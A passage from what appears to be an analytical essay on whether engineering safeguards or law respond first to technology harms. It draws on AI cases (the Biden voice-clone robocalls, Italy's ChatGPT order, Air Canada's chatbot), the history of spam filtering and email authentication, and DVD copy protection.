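The main reply is that lawyers underrate the other pressures on a company. Bad publicity drives customers away, insurers may charge more or refuse cover, and a bank or hospital buying software can write safety requirements into the contract. In the numerical example, these pressures all increase the company's own loss of 4, and they only have to raise it above 10.

Some evidence suggests that safeguards can arrive without legal pressure. FaceApp, a photo-editing app, withdrew a "hot" filter after critics said that it reinforced racist standards of beauty. An insurer helped to start the Cornell research on crashes. Ford's experience in 1956 persuaded Ronan that safety sells, contrary to the industry's claims at the time. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane (2015) estimates that these technologies have saved 613,501 American lives since 1960. His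 estimate includes some equipment that carmakers installed before any rule required it, and improvements that no rule ever required, such as devices that limit the force of a seat belt on the chest.

These pressures are strongest when the victims are customers who can tell which company hurt them. They are much weaker when the victims are strangers, as with exhaust fumes or a fake image of someone who has never used the product. Reputation also restrains well-known companies more than obscure ones. Hartzog and colleagues doubt that every company in an unregulated industry will hold back a dangerous but profitable product such as facial recognition. Pressure from insurers often originates in the law, since a liability insurer worries about outsiders' injuries mainly because a court could make its client pay for them.

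When a company adds an expensive safeguard with no lawsuit in sight, people who think safeguards wait for legal pressure can always say the company feared a future law. If they don't need evidence of that fear, no example could disprove their claim, so it tells us little.

### Mandates that fix the wrong design

The other reply is that mandates do make companies act, but may lock in a poor design. Dickinson makes this complaint about technology-specific statutes, and seat belts are a good example. A 1973 federal rule led carmakers to fit ignition interlocks, which kept a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Belt use reached 60% or more in some 1974 models, but drivers hated the interlocks, and Congress repealed the rule within a year. It also cancelled a programme that rewarded states for passing belt laws, and the episode made officials cautious about proposing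 such laws for years.

The rule on automatic protection had a similar effect over a longer period. Regulators proposed it in 1970, cancelled it in 1981 and settled it in 1984, after the Supreme Court told them to reconsider. The National Academies' *The Impact of Legislation, Enforcement, and Sanctions on Safety Belt Use* (2007) suggests that this dispute may have slowed the effort to get people to wear the belts already in their cars. Safeguards can therefore be left waiting for a rule that takes 14 years to settle.

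The Clean Air Act largely avoided the problem of a frozen design because it set limits on emissions and left the method to the carmakers. Honda met the 1975 limits with a redesigned engine and no converter. Legislators can copy this approach only where they can measure the harm. A laboratory can measure the pollutants a car emits per mile, but there is no comparable test for manipulation by a chatbot. Hartzog and colleagues cite the legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman's point that even choosing a mathematical definition of fairness is a political decision. A mandate on bias might have to prescribe a particular audit, and companies could keep performing it long after engineers had found a better one.

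## The view that existing law can act at once

Several law professors reject the assumption, shared by both views so far, that law mainly arrives after a technology has done damage. Laws on fraud and careless injury already apply when someone uses a new tool to deceive or injure another person, so nobody has to wait for a legislature. A company that expects those laws to apply may also make its product safer before launch. If so, law is often present from the start, and it is a mistake to ask whether it can catch up.

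### The law of the horse

The best-known version of this view comes from Frank Easterbrook, a US federal appeals judge. Easterbrook (1996), in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, recalled a law school dean who was proud that his school offered no course on the law of the horse. Many cases involve horses, because people sell them, race them and get kicked by them. But a student who read only those cases would learn little about contracts or negligence, and would understand horse cases less well. Easterbrook thought lawyers should likewise get the general rules right and then apply them to computer networks. In his view, if computers make illegal copying cheaper, the government may need more prosecutors, but it doesn't need a different law.

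Easterbrook argued mainly that lawyers who write special rules for a technology they don't understand will get them wrong, and he expected most of what he knew about cyberspace to be out of date within five years. His support for existing law was qualified. He admitted that copyright law still did not deal well with the photocopier, and he wanted some changes, such as clearer property rights in internet domain names.

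In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) replied that lawyers could learn something general from cyberspace. Software constrains what people can do, much as law does, so governments can regulate people by regulating software. Requiring a filter or a watermark works this way.

### How far general law stretches

In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard (2021) argue that existing law already covers new technologies. For example, someone who invents the first "thingamabob" must still obey commercial law when selling it and pay for hitting someone with it. They accept that law lags behind some technologies, but consider these the exception and think people overestimate the problem because law's failures make headlines and its successes don't. This is plausible, but they don't count how many technologies existing law handled well or badly.

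Many inventions raise no legal problem. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, gives the electric can opener as an example, and repeats an old joke about a Vermont justice of the peace who could not decide a dispute over a butter churn because he found no law of churns. Bennett Moses also describes four legal problems that new technology can cause: society may need a special rule, such as a ban; it may be unclear how an old rule applies; an old rule may cover too much or too little; or the reason for an old rule may have disappeared.

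Courts can clear up uncertainty about a law by deciding cases, but they are less able to extend one that covers too little. In 2007 the main US disability discrimination law protected people with a current impairment, but it probably did not protect a healthy person whom an employer rejected after a genetic test showed a risk of future disease. Congress filled the gap with a separate statute in 2008.

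Judges and governments can also stretch an old rule too far. A warship must ensure the safety of a merchant ship's passengers and crew before sinking it, and treaties of 1930 and 1936 applied this rule to submarines. A submarine has no room for those people, and Crootof and Ard note that navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War. The treaties still technically bind the countries that joined them. Applying existing law hastily can therefore leave a bad rule that is hard to remove, which is the usual complaint about early statutes.

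How quickly existing law can act depends largely on whether officials see a technology as new. *Does Technology Drive Law?* (Jones, 2017) compares decisions on the OncoMouse, a mouse genetically engineered to develop cancer. The United States granted a patent on it. Canada's Supreme Court refused one, although the two countries' patent statutes used almost identical words. Jones concludes that technology does not dictate the legal response. This means that existing law is quick only when a regulator or judge is willing to treat a new technology as a case of something familiar.

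Supporters sometimes cite the amount of law that already applies to AI. Rinehart counts more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other governance documents at the US federal level alone. But unenforced rules protect few people, so cases with known dates are better evidence of how quickly existing law can act.

### The cloned Biden voice

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call that used a synthetic copy of President Biden's voice. According to prosecutors, the message suggested that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting in November. On 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law that restricts robocalls. The FCC (2024) announced that the ruling took effect immediately and would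 give state attorneys general new tools against voice-cloning scams.

Eighteen days is very fast, but the FCC had already opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had warned the public about scams with cloned voices in March 2023, almost 11 months before the ruling. ElevenLabs, whose voice-cloning software reportedly produced the recording, suspended the account responsible within a week of the calls. The suspension came sooner than the ruling but stopped only one customer, while the ruling applied to robocallers across the country.

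The ruling had little effect on the case that prompted it. On 23 May the FCC (2024) proposed a $6 million fine for Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, and imposed it on 26 September. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) relied on the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids certain deceptive uses of a false caller number. As Inside Global Tech (2024) pointed out, the agency did not accuse Kramer of breaking the robocall statute it had just interpreted. He would have faced the same fine if a human impressionist had recorded the message. The FCC could impose the fine without any law about AI, which supports the claim that general law covers many AI harms.

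Lingo Telecom, the company that transmitted the calls, agreed on 21 August to pay $1 million, half what the FCC had first sought (WBUR, 2024). In a separate criminal case, New Hampshire charged Kramer with 26 counts of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate (Georgetown University's Free Speech Project). Kramer admitted arranging the calls, but a jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025 (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

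Collecting a fine also takes much longer than imposing it. Kramer had 30 days to pay before the government would turn to the Justice Department, according to CyberScoop. In an earlier case, the FCC fined Scott Rhodes, another robocaller, about $9.9 million in January 2021. The Justice Department sued him for the money that September, and the case was still in court in October 2023, 33 months after the fine. Phone companies had meanwhile challenged the way the FCC imposes fines, and the Supreme Court upheld it only in June 2026, according to *Supreme Court upholds FCC's ability to penalize AT&T and Verizon* (Birle, 2026). Any money collected goes to the government, not to the voters who received the calls.

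### Italy and ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority acted even faster. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. On 30 March the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited the leak, and objected that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. The authority relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had applied since May 2018. OpenAI blocked access from Italy the next day.

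On 11 April the authority listed the changes it wanted, and on 28 April ChatGPT became available in Italy again. Returning Italian users had to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent, and new users had to give a date of birth. OpenAI published more about how it used personal data and gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. A few days earlier, it had also let users everywhere switch off their chat history, though it may have planned that feature anyway.

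Engineers needed at most four weeks to add these controls, so engineering time does not explain why they were missing when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. More likely, nobody had yet made OpenAI add them, which supports the view that safeguards come only after legal pressure. The age button was aimed at Italian users, which also supports this view.

The episode also counts against a strong version of the existing-law view. The GDPR had applied for four and a half years when ChatGPT launched, yet the product lacked controls the regulator considered necessary. Existing law can shape products before launch, and may well have done so in ways outsiders can't see, but these controls came only after an enforcement order.

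The controls were also partial, because a child could click the button. In December 2024, 21 months after the leak, the authority announced a €15 million fine, in which users had no share. One of its complaints was still that OpenAI had lacked a proper age check. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot's answer, Moffatt could buy a ticket at once and claim the reduction within 90 days. But Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot's answer was misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

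British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* on 14 February 2024. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information on which a customer reasonably relied. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, including a chatbot's answers. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees, within 14 days.

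Moffatt won without any new legislation. But the ruling came about 15 months after the wrong answer and a year after the airline admitted the mistake, while correcting one answer should have taken a few days. The decision does not bind other courts, but lawyers elsewhere can cite it as an example.

| Case | Event | Wait for first order or ruling | Wait until someone ordered or agreed a payment | Recipient of the money |
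|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden robocalls | 21 January 2024 | 18 days | 7 months | US government |
| ChatGPT in Italy | 20 March 2023 | 10 days | 21 months | Italian state |
| Air Canada | November 2022 | 15 months | 15 months | The customer |

The regulators acted quickly because they did not need a trial. The only victim in the table who was awarded money had to bring a case himself and waited 15 months for it.

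### What existing law needs in order to work

These are famous cases in which the authorities responded. In the incidents that Xiao and colleagues studied, legal complaints were uncommon and compensation was even rarer, although general law may in principle have covered many more of them.

An injured person first needs someone to sue. Kramer was easy to sue because he was in the United States and admitted what he had done. A scammer who clones a grandson's voice from abroad may never be identified. Even when every company involved is known, it may be unclear which one is responsible. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that regulators spent years applying employment, credit and other sector-specific rules to systems built for a single task. With general-purpose AI, one company may train a model, another adapt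 it and a third put it into an app, and each can blame the others. Air Canada's case was simple because the airline had put the chatbot on its own website.

Proof is another problem. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and a receipt for the ticket, but a job applicant rejected by an AI system will find it hard to show that a fair system would have chosen differently.

The cost of suing is another obstacle. Moffatt could afford to claim about C$800 because the tribunal charged C$125 and did not require a lawyer. In an ordinary court, a lawyer would have cost more than the claim was worth. Such costs make it harder for victims to get compensation. They also weaken deterrence, because a company that expects few victims to sue has less reason to pay for a safeguard.

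Supporters of existing law can answer that these are reasons to fund more enforcement, as Easterbrook suggested for copying, and to let regulators act for people who can't afford to. Italy's authority acted for every ChatGPT user in the country. This is a good answer when there is an identifiable company to pursue, but it doesn't help much against anonymous criminals, and a new statute wouldn't either.

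### New statutes can be quick but fragile

Recent lawmaking in American states complicates the claim that legislation takes years. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, or about one in eight, according to Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) in *Mapping AI Policy*. They report that the number of bills had nearly doubled in a year, although trackers count differently and Thierer's higher total for 2024 implies slower growth.

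Laws on election deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of candidates, spread especially fast. Texas passed an early one in 2019. Curi and Deehan (2026) reported in *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* that 29 states had such laws in effect by June 2026. Minnesota and Texas ban these fakes for a set period before an election, and Maryland bans them all year. The other states require a label or other disclosure.

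Two more states passed laws that courts struck down for violating the First Amendment. California's governor signed one on 17 September 2024, and it took effect at once. A federal judge blocked most of it 15 days later. A judge blocked Hawaii's law in January 2026. Both judges worried that the laws were broad enough to discourage parody and satire. Some of the 29 remaining laws may fail in the same way when challenged, though a labelling rule is probably easier to defend than a ban.

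Kramer's fine suggests why general law can hold up better in court. A ban on deceptive caller numbers does not require a judge to decide whether a political message is true, so it raises fewer questions about free speech. But the ban does not cover a fake video that a campaign posts online.

A law that passes quickly can also be slow to take effect. Colorado enacted a broad statute on discrimination by AI systems in May 2024, then postponed its main duties until June 2026 at the earliest. Some states are slow to pass laws in the first place. The Massachusetts House passed two bills on election deepfakes in February 2026, but the Senate had not acted on them by late August, even though a Republican candidate's advertisement had already used a clone of the governor's voice.

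Lawmakers can also make a small change to an old law. In 1970 the US courts amended their rules on exchanging evidence to make clear that the rules covered computer data. In 2024 California specified that its general privacy statute covers personal information in the output of AI systems. Such amendments remove doubt without creating a separate law of AI, and Easterbrook's argument gives little reason to object to them.

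### Where the three views part

Supporters of the three views agree on more than they usually admit. Nearly all of them accept that engineers can change software faster than legislatures can pass statutes. They disagree on four points that cases with known dates can help settle.

| Disputed point | Engineering comes first | Safeguards wait for legal pressure | Existing law can act at once |
|---|---|---|---|
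| Do companies deploy safeguards unforced? | Usually, and within days or weeks | Only if the safeguard is cheap or the harm hurts the company | Companies are never wholly unforced, because general law applies from launch |
| Do safeguards hold without law? | Yes, because companies keep improving them | No, because companies neglect or drop those that cost them money | General law is usually enough to hold them in place |
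| Does law cause deployment? | Rarely, because statutes come later | Often, through lawsuits, fines and mandates | Often, because companies expect to be liable |
| Who is quicker in a sudden crisis? | Engineers | Engineers could be, if their employer wanted it | Regulators can be, if an old statute fits |

The claim that companies always act under some compulsion, like the claim that they act out of fear of a future law, can be tested only with evidence of their motives or a comparison between jurisdictions.

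The Italian case gives some support to both sides on crises. On the day the bug appeared, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline to fix it, ten days before the regulator's order. The leak embarrassed the company and threatened its subscriptions, so it had its own reasons to hurry. The missing age check did the company little harm, and it added one only after the order.

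## Spam: filters, lawsuits and statutes

Much of the harm from spam falls on email providers, the companies that can stop it. They store and process every junk message, answer complaints and lose annoyed customers. If the externality argument is right, providers should have deployed filters without legal pressure. They did, but the early filters often failed, and one large provider soon needed a court's help.

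### From the first mass message to the first injunction

In May 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketer at the computer maker DEC, emailed an advertisement to about 400 people on ARPANET, the US government network that preceded the internet. The network's managers objected, and mass advertising stayed rare for years. It became a public problem in April 1994, when the lawyers Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel advertised their green card services across thousands of groups on Usenet, an online discussion system. This section measures lags from that month.

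CompuServe, an American online service, soon had the same problem with email. Around October 1995 it told Cyber Promotions, a bulk advertiser, to stop using its equipment, and said it was taking steps to block the company's messages. Cyber Promotions falsified its return addresses and disguised its servers, so the mail kept arriving. In November 1996 CompuServe received about 9,970 complaints about junk mail, up from about 200 the previous year. Subscribers paid for time online, so deleting spam cost them money, and many closed their accounts.

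CompuServe sued Cyber Promotions for trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with someone's movable property, and won a temporary order in October 1996. On 3 February 1997, in *CompuServe Incorporated vs. Cyber Promotions, Inc*, Judge James Graham (1997) extended that order and barred Cyber Promotions from sending unsolicited advertisements to CompuServe's subscribers while the case continued. He accepted that the messages harmed CompuServe by using up disk space and processing power and by damaging its goodwill. But he added that owners should try reasonable technical measures before going to court. The injunction bound only Cyber Promotions, which could still email everyone who used another provider.

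In 1997 the engineer Paul Vixie started the Real-time Blackhole List, a shared list of addresses that sent or relayed spam. Any mail server could check it before accepting a message, so a provider that tolerated spammers risked having other providers refuse its honest customers' mail too. This was unfair to those customers, but it gave providers a reason to stop outgoing spam, which had mostly hurt people who weren't their customers.

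Washington State's statute took effect in June 1998. It banned commercial email with false routing information or a misleading subject line. That October, the state sued Jason Heckel, an Oregon man who advertised a booklet by bulk email. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2000, ruling that the statute burdened trade between states. Washington's Supreme Court reversed that decision and upheld the statute in June 2001, three years after it took effect.

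### How a statistical filter works

Early filters used rules that engineers wrote by hand. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) found that searching for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam he had collected, but also 1.2% of his legitimate mail. Stricter rules caught more legitimate mail, and losing a real message is much worse for most people than seeing an advertisement.

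A Bayesian filter uses word counts instead. It takes its name from Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. Someone sorts 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones into two piles.
2. The filter counts how many messages in each pile contain each word. Suppose "refinance" appears in 200 of the spam messages (20%) and 10 of the legitimate ones (1%). It is therefore 20 times as common in spam.
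3. A new message arrives containing "refinance". If spam and legitimate mail were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 20 to 1 that it is spam, which is a probability of 20/21, or about 95%.
4. The message also contains "guaranteed", which appears in 150 of the spam messages and 30 of the legitimate ones, so it is five times as common in spam. The odds become 20 × 5, or 100 to 1, and the probability rises to 99%.
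5. The filter moves the message to the junk folder if the probability exceeds a threshold, such as 90%.

Words that are more common in legitimate mail lower the odds that a message is spam. If the second word had been "Thursday", found in 10 of the spam messages and 100 of the legitimate ones, the odds would have fallen from 20:1 to 2:1. The probability of spam would then be 67%, and the filter would deliver the message.

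The starting odds also matter. If four in five incoming messages are spam, the odds start at 4 to 1, and "refinance" alone raises the probability of spam to almost 99%. Multiplying the odds this way assumes that words occur independently, but "refinance" and "guaranteed" tend to appear together. The resulting probabilities are often too extreme, but the filter still classifies a message correctly if its probability falls on the right side of the threshold.

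Paul Graham's version used the fifteen most telling words in each message and doubled the counts from legitimate mail to reduce the risk of misfiling it. It missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and misfiled no legitimate ones. These results come from one programmer's mailbox, where the word "Lisp" (a programming language) was a reliable sign of a real correspondent. A filter shared by millions of people has no comparable word to rely on. The method's lasting advantage is that its counts change as users report spam, so when spammers misspell a word to evade the filter, the misspelling soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the original.

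Bayesian spam filters took about five years to spread, partly because the first versions were not good enough to use. Paul Graham acknowledged in *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003) that researchers had presented two such filters at a conference in 1998, but the better one caught only 92% of spam and misfiled more than 1% of legitimate mail. By August 2003, according to Graham's *So Far, So Good* (2003), the filters were common enough for spammers to write messages designed to beat them.

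Paul Graham also thought law could help filters. Some state laws led the more respectable spammers to include standard unsubscribe instructions, which a filter can easily recognise.

### What the CAN-SPAM Act changed

Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in December 2003, and it took effect on 1 January 2004, 117 months after the green card advertisements. The Act requires senders of commercial email to give accurate routing information, an honest subject line, a postal address and a working way to opt out. It does not ban unsolicited commercial email, as the legal news service Out-Law pointed out. It also overrode most of a stricter California statute, due to take effect the same day, that would have required senders to get consent first.

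In its mandatory report to Congress, *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) called the Act effective in two respects: legitimate marketers were following the rules, and enforcers had another tool against spammers. FTC staff found that 89 of 100 leading online retailers honoured opt-out requests. The FTC, the Justice Department, states and internet providers had brought more than 50 cases.

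The FTC attributed the fall in spam reaching inboxes to better technology. In the summer of 2005, its staff posted email addresses online and found that two free email services blocked 86% and 95% of the resulting spam.

The figures for spam sent are much less encouraging. MessageLabs, a filtering company, put spam at 63% of email just before the Act took effect and at 65% in July 2005, after a peak the previous summer. AOL nevertheless reported that its members received 75% less spam in 2004 than in 2003. Most likely, spammers sent about as much as before and filters stopped more of it. The lawyer Edward Naughton, quoted in UPI's *The Web* (2005), called the Act "largely ineffective". Nobody knows how much spam there would have been without it, but by 2014 estimates put spam at around 90% of all email.

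Enforcers struggled because they often could not find the sender. The FTC estimated that 60% to 80% of spam came from hijacked computers whose owners were unaware. The agency also had no power to make foreign companies hand over records. After more than 60 spam cases, the FTC named three difficulties in 2004: locating the spammer, proving responsibility and collecting money. In one early case under the Act, the defendants accepted a judgment of $230,000 but had to pay only $20,000 because they could not afford the rest. Another defendant agreed in June 2005 to pay $485,000 to compensate consumers.

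Businesses reportedly spent $300 million on anti-spam products in 2003 and nearly $1 billion in 2004. Filters had reduced the nuisance of spam, but recipients and their providers were still paying for it.

### What authentication proves

The original email system does not check who sent a message. Anyone can put a false address on the "From" line, just as anyone can write a false return address on an envelope. Engineers have added three checks:

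- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework): the owner of a domain, such as ftc.gov, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail): the sending server adds a digital signature, and the receiving server checks it against a key that the domain's owner has published. A valid signature also shows that nobody has altered the signed parts of the message.
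- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance): the receiving server checks that the domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the address the reader sees. The domain's owner also publishes an instruction to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

A pass shows that the message came from a server the domain's owner authorised, or carries the domain's signature, but not that the message is honest. A scammer can register a domain that resembles a bank's and pass all three checks, and so can someone who has broken into a real account. The main benefit is that once a provider can trust the domain name on a message, it can track how that domain behaves and filter its mail accordingly.

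Authentication spread slowly, probably because much of the benefit goes to recipients, whom it protects from forgeries. For years, companies lost little by not setting it up. According to the FTC, industry representatives proposed in 2005 that unauthenticated mail face extra scrutiny from that November. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) cites later surveys in which only 47% and 54.1% of leading websites' domains had published an SPF list, and identifies mistakes in such lists that let forged mail through.

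Adoption was much faster when it was compulsory. In 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to adopt all three checks, and their use of DMARC rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026). A government can compel its own agencies more easily than private companies, but large email providers were able to compel the companies. Gmail began requiring some form of authentication in 2022, and *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received then fell by 75%.

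Gmail and Yahoo announced stricter rules for 2024. Since February of that year, Gmail has required anyone sending about 5,000 messages a day to its accounts to use all three checks and keep spam complaints low. Marketers must also offer one-click unsubscribing and act on requests within two days, whereas CAN-SPAM allows ten business days. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* imposed similar authentication rules on high-volume senders to Outlook.com from May 2025. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail stepped up its rejections in November 2025, twenty years after the date in the industry's original timeline.

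Gmail's rules for senders are private but carry real penalties, since a company whose mail Gmail rejects may lose customers. The rules spread a safeguard that senders had neglected, without the need for legislation. But no legislature approved them, and a sender that objects has little recourse except to ask Google.

### Why robocalls went differently

With robocalls, the law came decades before the technical safeguard. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of December 1991, which the FCC later applied to AI-cloned voices, banned recorded advertising calls to homes without consent. Scammers ignored it and learned to display false numbers. The FCC's chairman urged phone companies to authenticate caller ID, but Congress eventually had to require it in the TRACED Act of 30 December 2019. Large companies had until 30 June 2021 to comply in the internet-based parts of their networks. The largest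 met that deadline, only 18 months after the mandate but more than 29 years after the ban.

The system, called STIR/SHAKEN, resembles DKIM. The company where a call starts signs it and rates how sure it is that the caller may use the number. The receiving company uses the rating to decide whether to connect, label or block the call. The system cannot detect whether a call is a scam or uses a synthetic voice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026).

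Call authentication has had modest results. In early 2026 only about 45% of calls carried the top rating, and Americans received 4.2 billion robocalls that April, about 13 each, although some were legal. The top rating also offers little assurance. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for tighter rules, cites evidence that 89.4% of calls from the ten companies that generated the most robocalls had the top rating.

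The most important difference is that email providers earned nothing from spam and bore part of its cost, while phone companies earn money by carrying calls, including illegal ones. The FCC believes the prospect of this revenue deters some phone companies from making even basic checks on the other companies whose calls they accept. One analysis in the FCC's record traced 80% of illegal calls to 25 carriers, so finding the culprits doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

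Incentives are only part of the explanation. Judge Graham held that CompuServe was not a public utility, so it could refuse unwanted mail. American phone companies generally had a duty to connect calls, and the FCC did not authorise them to block calls from lists of suspect numbers until 2017. The law therefore delayed a safeguard as well as eventually requiring one. Email is also easier to filter, because a provider can scan a message before delivering it, while a phone company can't know what a caller will say. Still, if robocalls had cost phone companies money, the companies would have had more reason to press for permission to block them and to build better tools.

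### Which side arrived first

For email spam in the United States, each side won some of the milestones.

| Milestone | Engineering | Law | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action against a bulk sender | CompuServe tries to block Cyber Promotions, about October 1995 (18 months) | Injunction against Cyber Promotions' advertising, February 1997 (34 months) | Engineering, by about 16 months |
| National reach | Filters at nine providers with over 60% of consumer accounts, by mid-2005 (at most 135 months) | CAN-SPAM in force, January 2004 (117 months) | Unclear |
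| Evidence of much less spam in inboxes | Tests and company figures, 2004–2005 | None for the Act alone | Engineering |
| Payment to consumers | None | Settlement of June 2005 (134 months) | Law |

Engineering clearly reached the first and most useful milestones before law did. The national comparison is close because providers may have switched on good filters well before the FTC asked about them. Even if the statute came first, that would matter little, because it barely changed how much spam people saw. Law did better on compensation, but only for a small number of people. Robocalls followed the opposite order, with a statute in 1991 and a widespread safeguard in 2021.

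### How far this carries over to AI

The spam record is most encouraging for AI harms that hurt the company able to prevent them. The closest match is AI-written phishing, in which a scammer poses as a trusted organisation to obtain passwords. Gmail has the same reasons to block these messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. A chatbot that insults its paying users should also get a quick fix. The maker of a voice-cloning tool is more like a phone company, because it earns money from each customer, while the person deceived is usually not a customer.

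Spam filters also had good feedback. People recognise spam at a glance and can report it with one click, which provides data on the filter's mistakes, but a job applicant whom an AI system rejected unfairly may never find out. Errors also matter less with spam. A filter that misses one advertisement in a hundred is still good, but a safeguard that fails once in a hundred attempts could be useless against someone seeking help with a weapon, who can keep trying.

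Sender authentication may offer the most useful precedent. Most senders had little reason to adopt it until a few companies that controlled access to the senders' customers, including Google, demanded it. App stores, cloud providers and payment companies could make similar demands of AI developers much faster than a legislature could. Whether they would depends on what it would cost them. Google was protecting its own inboxes, whereas an app store would lose its share of the revenue from any app it refused.

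## Copy protection: digital locks and the law behind them

Spam filters run on the email provider's own machines, and the people who receive the mail want them to work. Film studios and record labels, by contrast, put copy protection on discs, players and computers that belong to their customers, some of whom want to get past it. Copyright owners therefore persuaded legislatures to ban tampering with these digital locks. Their experience is a good test of whether a safeguard can hold without legal backing, and of how much that backing adds.

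### How a digital lock works

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that limits what people can do with a film, song or book after buying it. DVDs use a lock called the Content Scramble System (CSS), which Judge Lewis Kaplan explained in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes*, a decision of August 2000:

1. A company that wants to make DVD players signs a licence with strict security terms and receives a set of secret keys to build into them.
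2. The studio encrypts the film, which means scrambling it so that only someone with the right keys can unscramble it.
3. The disc carries the scrambled film and some further keys.
4. The player uses both sets of keys to unscramble the film and show it, but does not let the viewer copy it.

Encryption usually protects a message from outsiders, and the sender trusts the recipient. With DRM, the recipient is also the person the sender wants to stop. For the customer to watch the film, the player has to contain everything needed to unlock it, including the keys. Engineers can only hide them.

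The lock also has to resist every customer, because one person who breaks it can share an unlocked copy with everyone else. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one buyer in 100,000 has the skill and patience to break it. If 10,000 people buy the film, the chance that none of them breaks the lock is about 90%. If a million buy it, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. A lock that would keep out nearly every customer is therefore almost certain to fail once a product is popular.

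### Laws that protect the lock

Congress first tried to limit copying by regulating recording devices. The *Audio Home Recording Act of 1992* required manufacturers of digital audio recorders to pay royalties and build in a "serial copy management system", which let people copy an original recording but not make further copies from the copy. Dickinson's complaint about technology-specific statutes applies to this law, which became outdated as people began using other devices. In June 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act did not cover the Rio, an early portable MP3 player that took its music from a computer. By then people were copying music on computers, which the Act did not cover either.

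The next laws protected whatever lock a copyright owner chose. In December 1996, countries at the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, agreed on two treaties that require members to provide legal remedies against people who get past copy protection. The United States implemented them through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of October 1998. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Study*, section 1201 bans breaking a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also bans supplying tools for breaking such locks or locks that prevent copying. The ban on tools took effect immediately, and the ban on breaking access locks took effect two years later.

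### DVDs: a broken lock with a law behind it

The studios worried about digital copies because, unlike videotape copies, they don't lose quality. They adopted CSS in 1996 and began selling DVDs in early 1997, so the safeguard was in place before the harm it was meant to prevent, and well before the DMCA. In late September 1999, Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he had met online worked out the keys and encryption method. Johansen published DeCSS, a program that unlocked the films.

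The studios sued the publisher of a hacker magazine and two others under the DMCA in January 2000. On 20 January, less than four months after the program appeared, Judge Kaplan ordered them to stop posting it. The publisher removed it but kept a list of links to other sites that offered it, and by July the list had nearly 500 entries. The court had quickly stopped the publisher from posting the program, but it was still easy to find.

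Norway is a rough comparison because it did not yet have a ban like the American one. Prosecutors there charged Johansen, but the courts acquitted him twice in 2003. The difference in law mattered a great deal to the people in court, but Americans could still download the program from foreign sites.

The DMCA was more useful against businesses. 321 Studios, which sold DVD-copying software in ordinary American shops, closed in 2004 after losing in court. The law could keep copying out of mainstream products, but not stop people who were willing to look for it. How much this achieved is disputed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Congress that easy, free copying software had been available online for years (EFF 2014). It also said that hackers had broken DVD encryption almost immediately, but this is an exaggeration, because DVDs had been on sale for about two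 and a half years by then.

### Napster: law before any safeguard

Music CDs had no digital lock. Napster, launched in June 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers, and neither Napster nor the record labels had a safeguard ready. The labels sued in December 1999 under ordinary copyright law. In July 2000 a judge ordered Napster to stop the unlicensed copying, but an appeals court suspended the order two days later. From March 2001 a narrower injunction required Napster to block songs the labels listed. Its filter matched file names and missed many songs. Napster went offline that July to improve the filter, and the judge would not let the service return until the filter worked completely. That September, Napster agreed to pay songwriters and music publishers $26 million.

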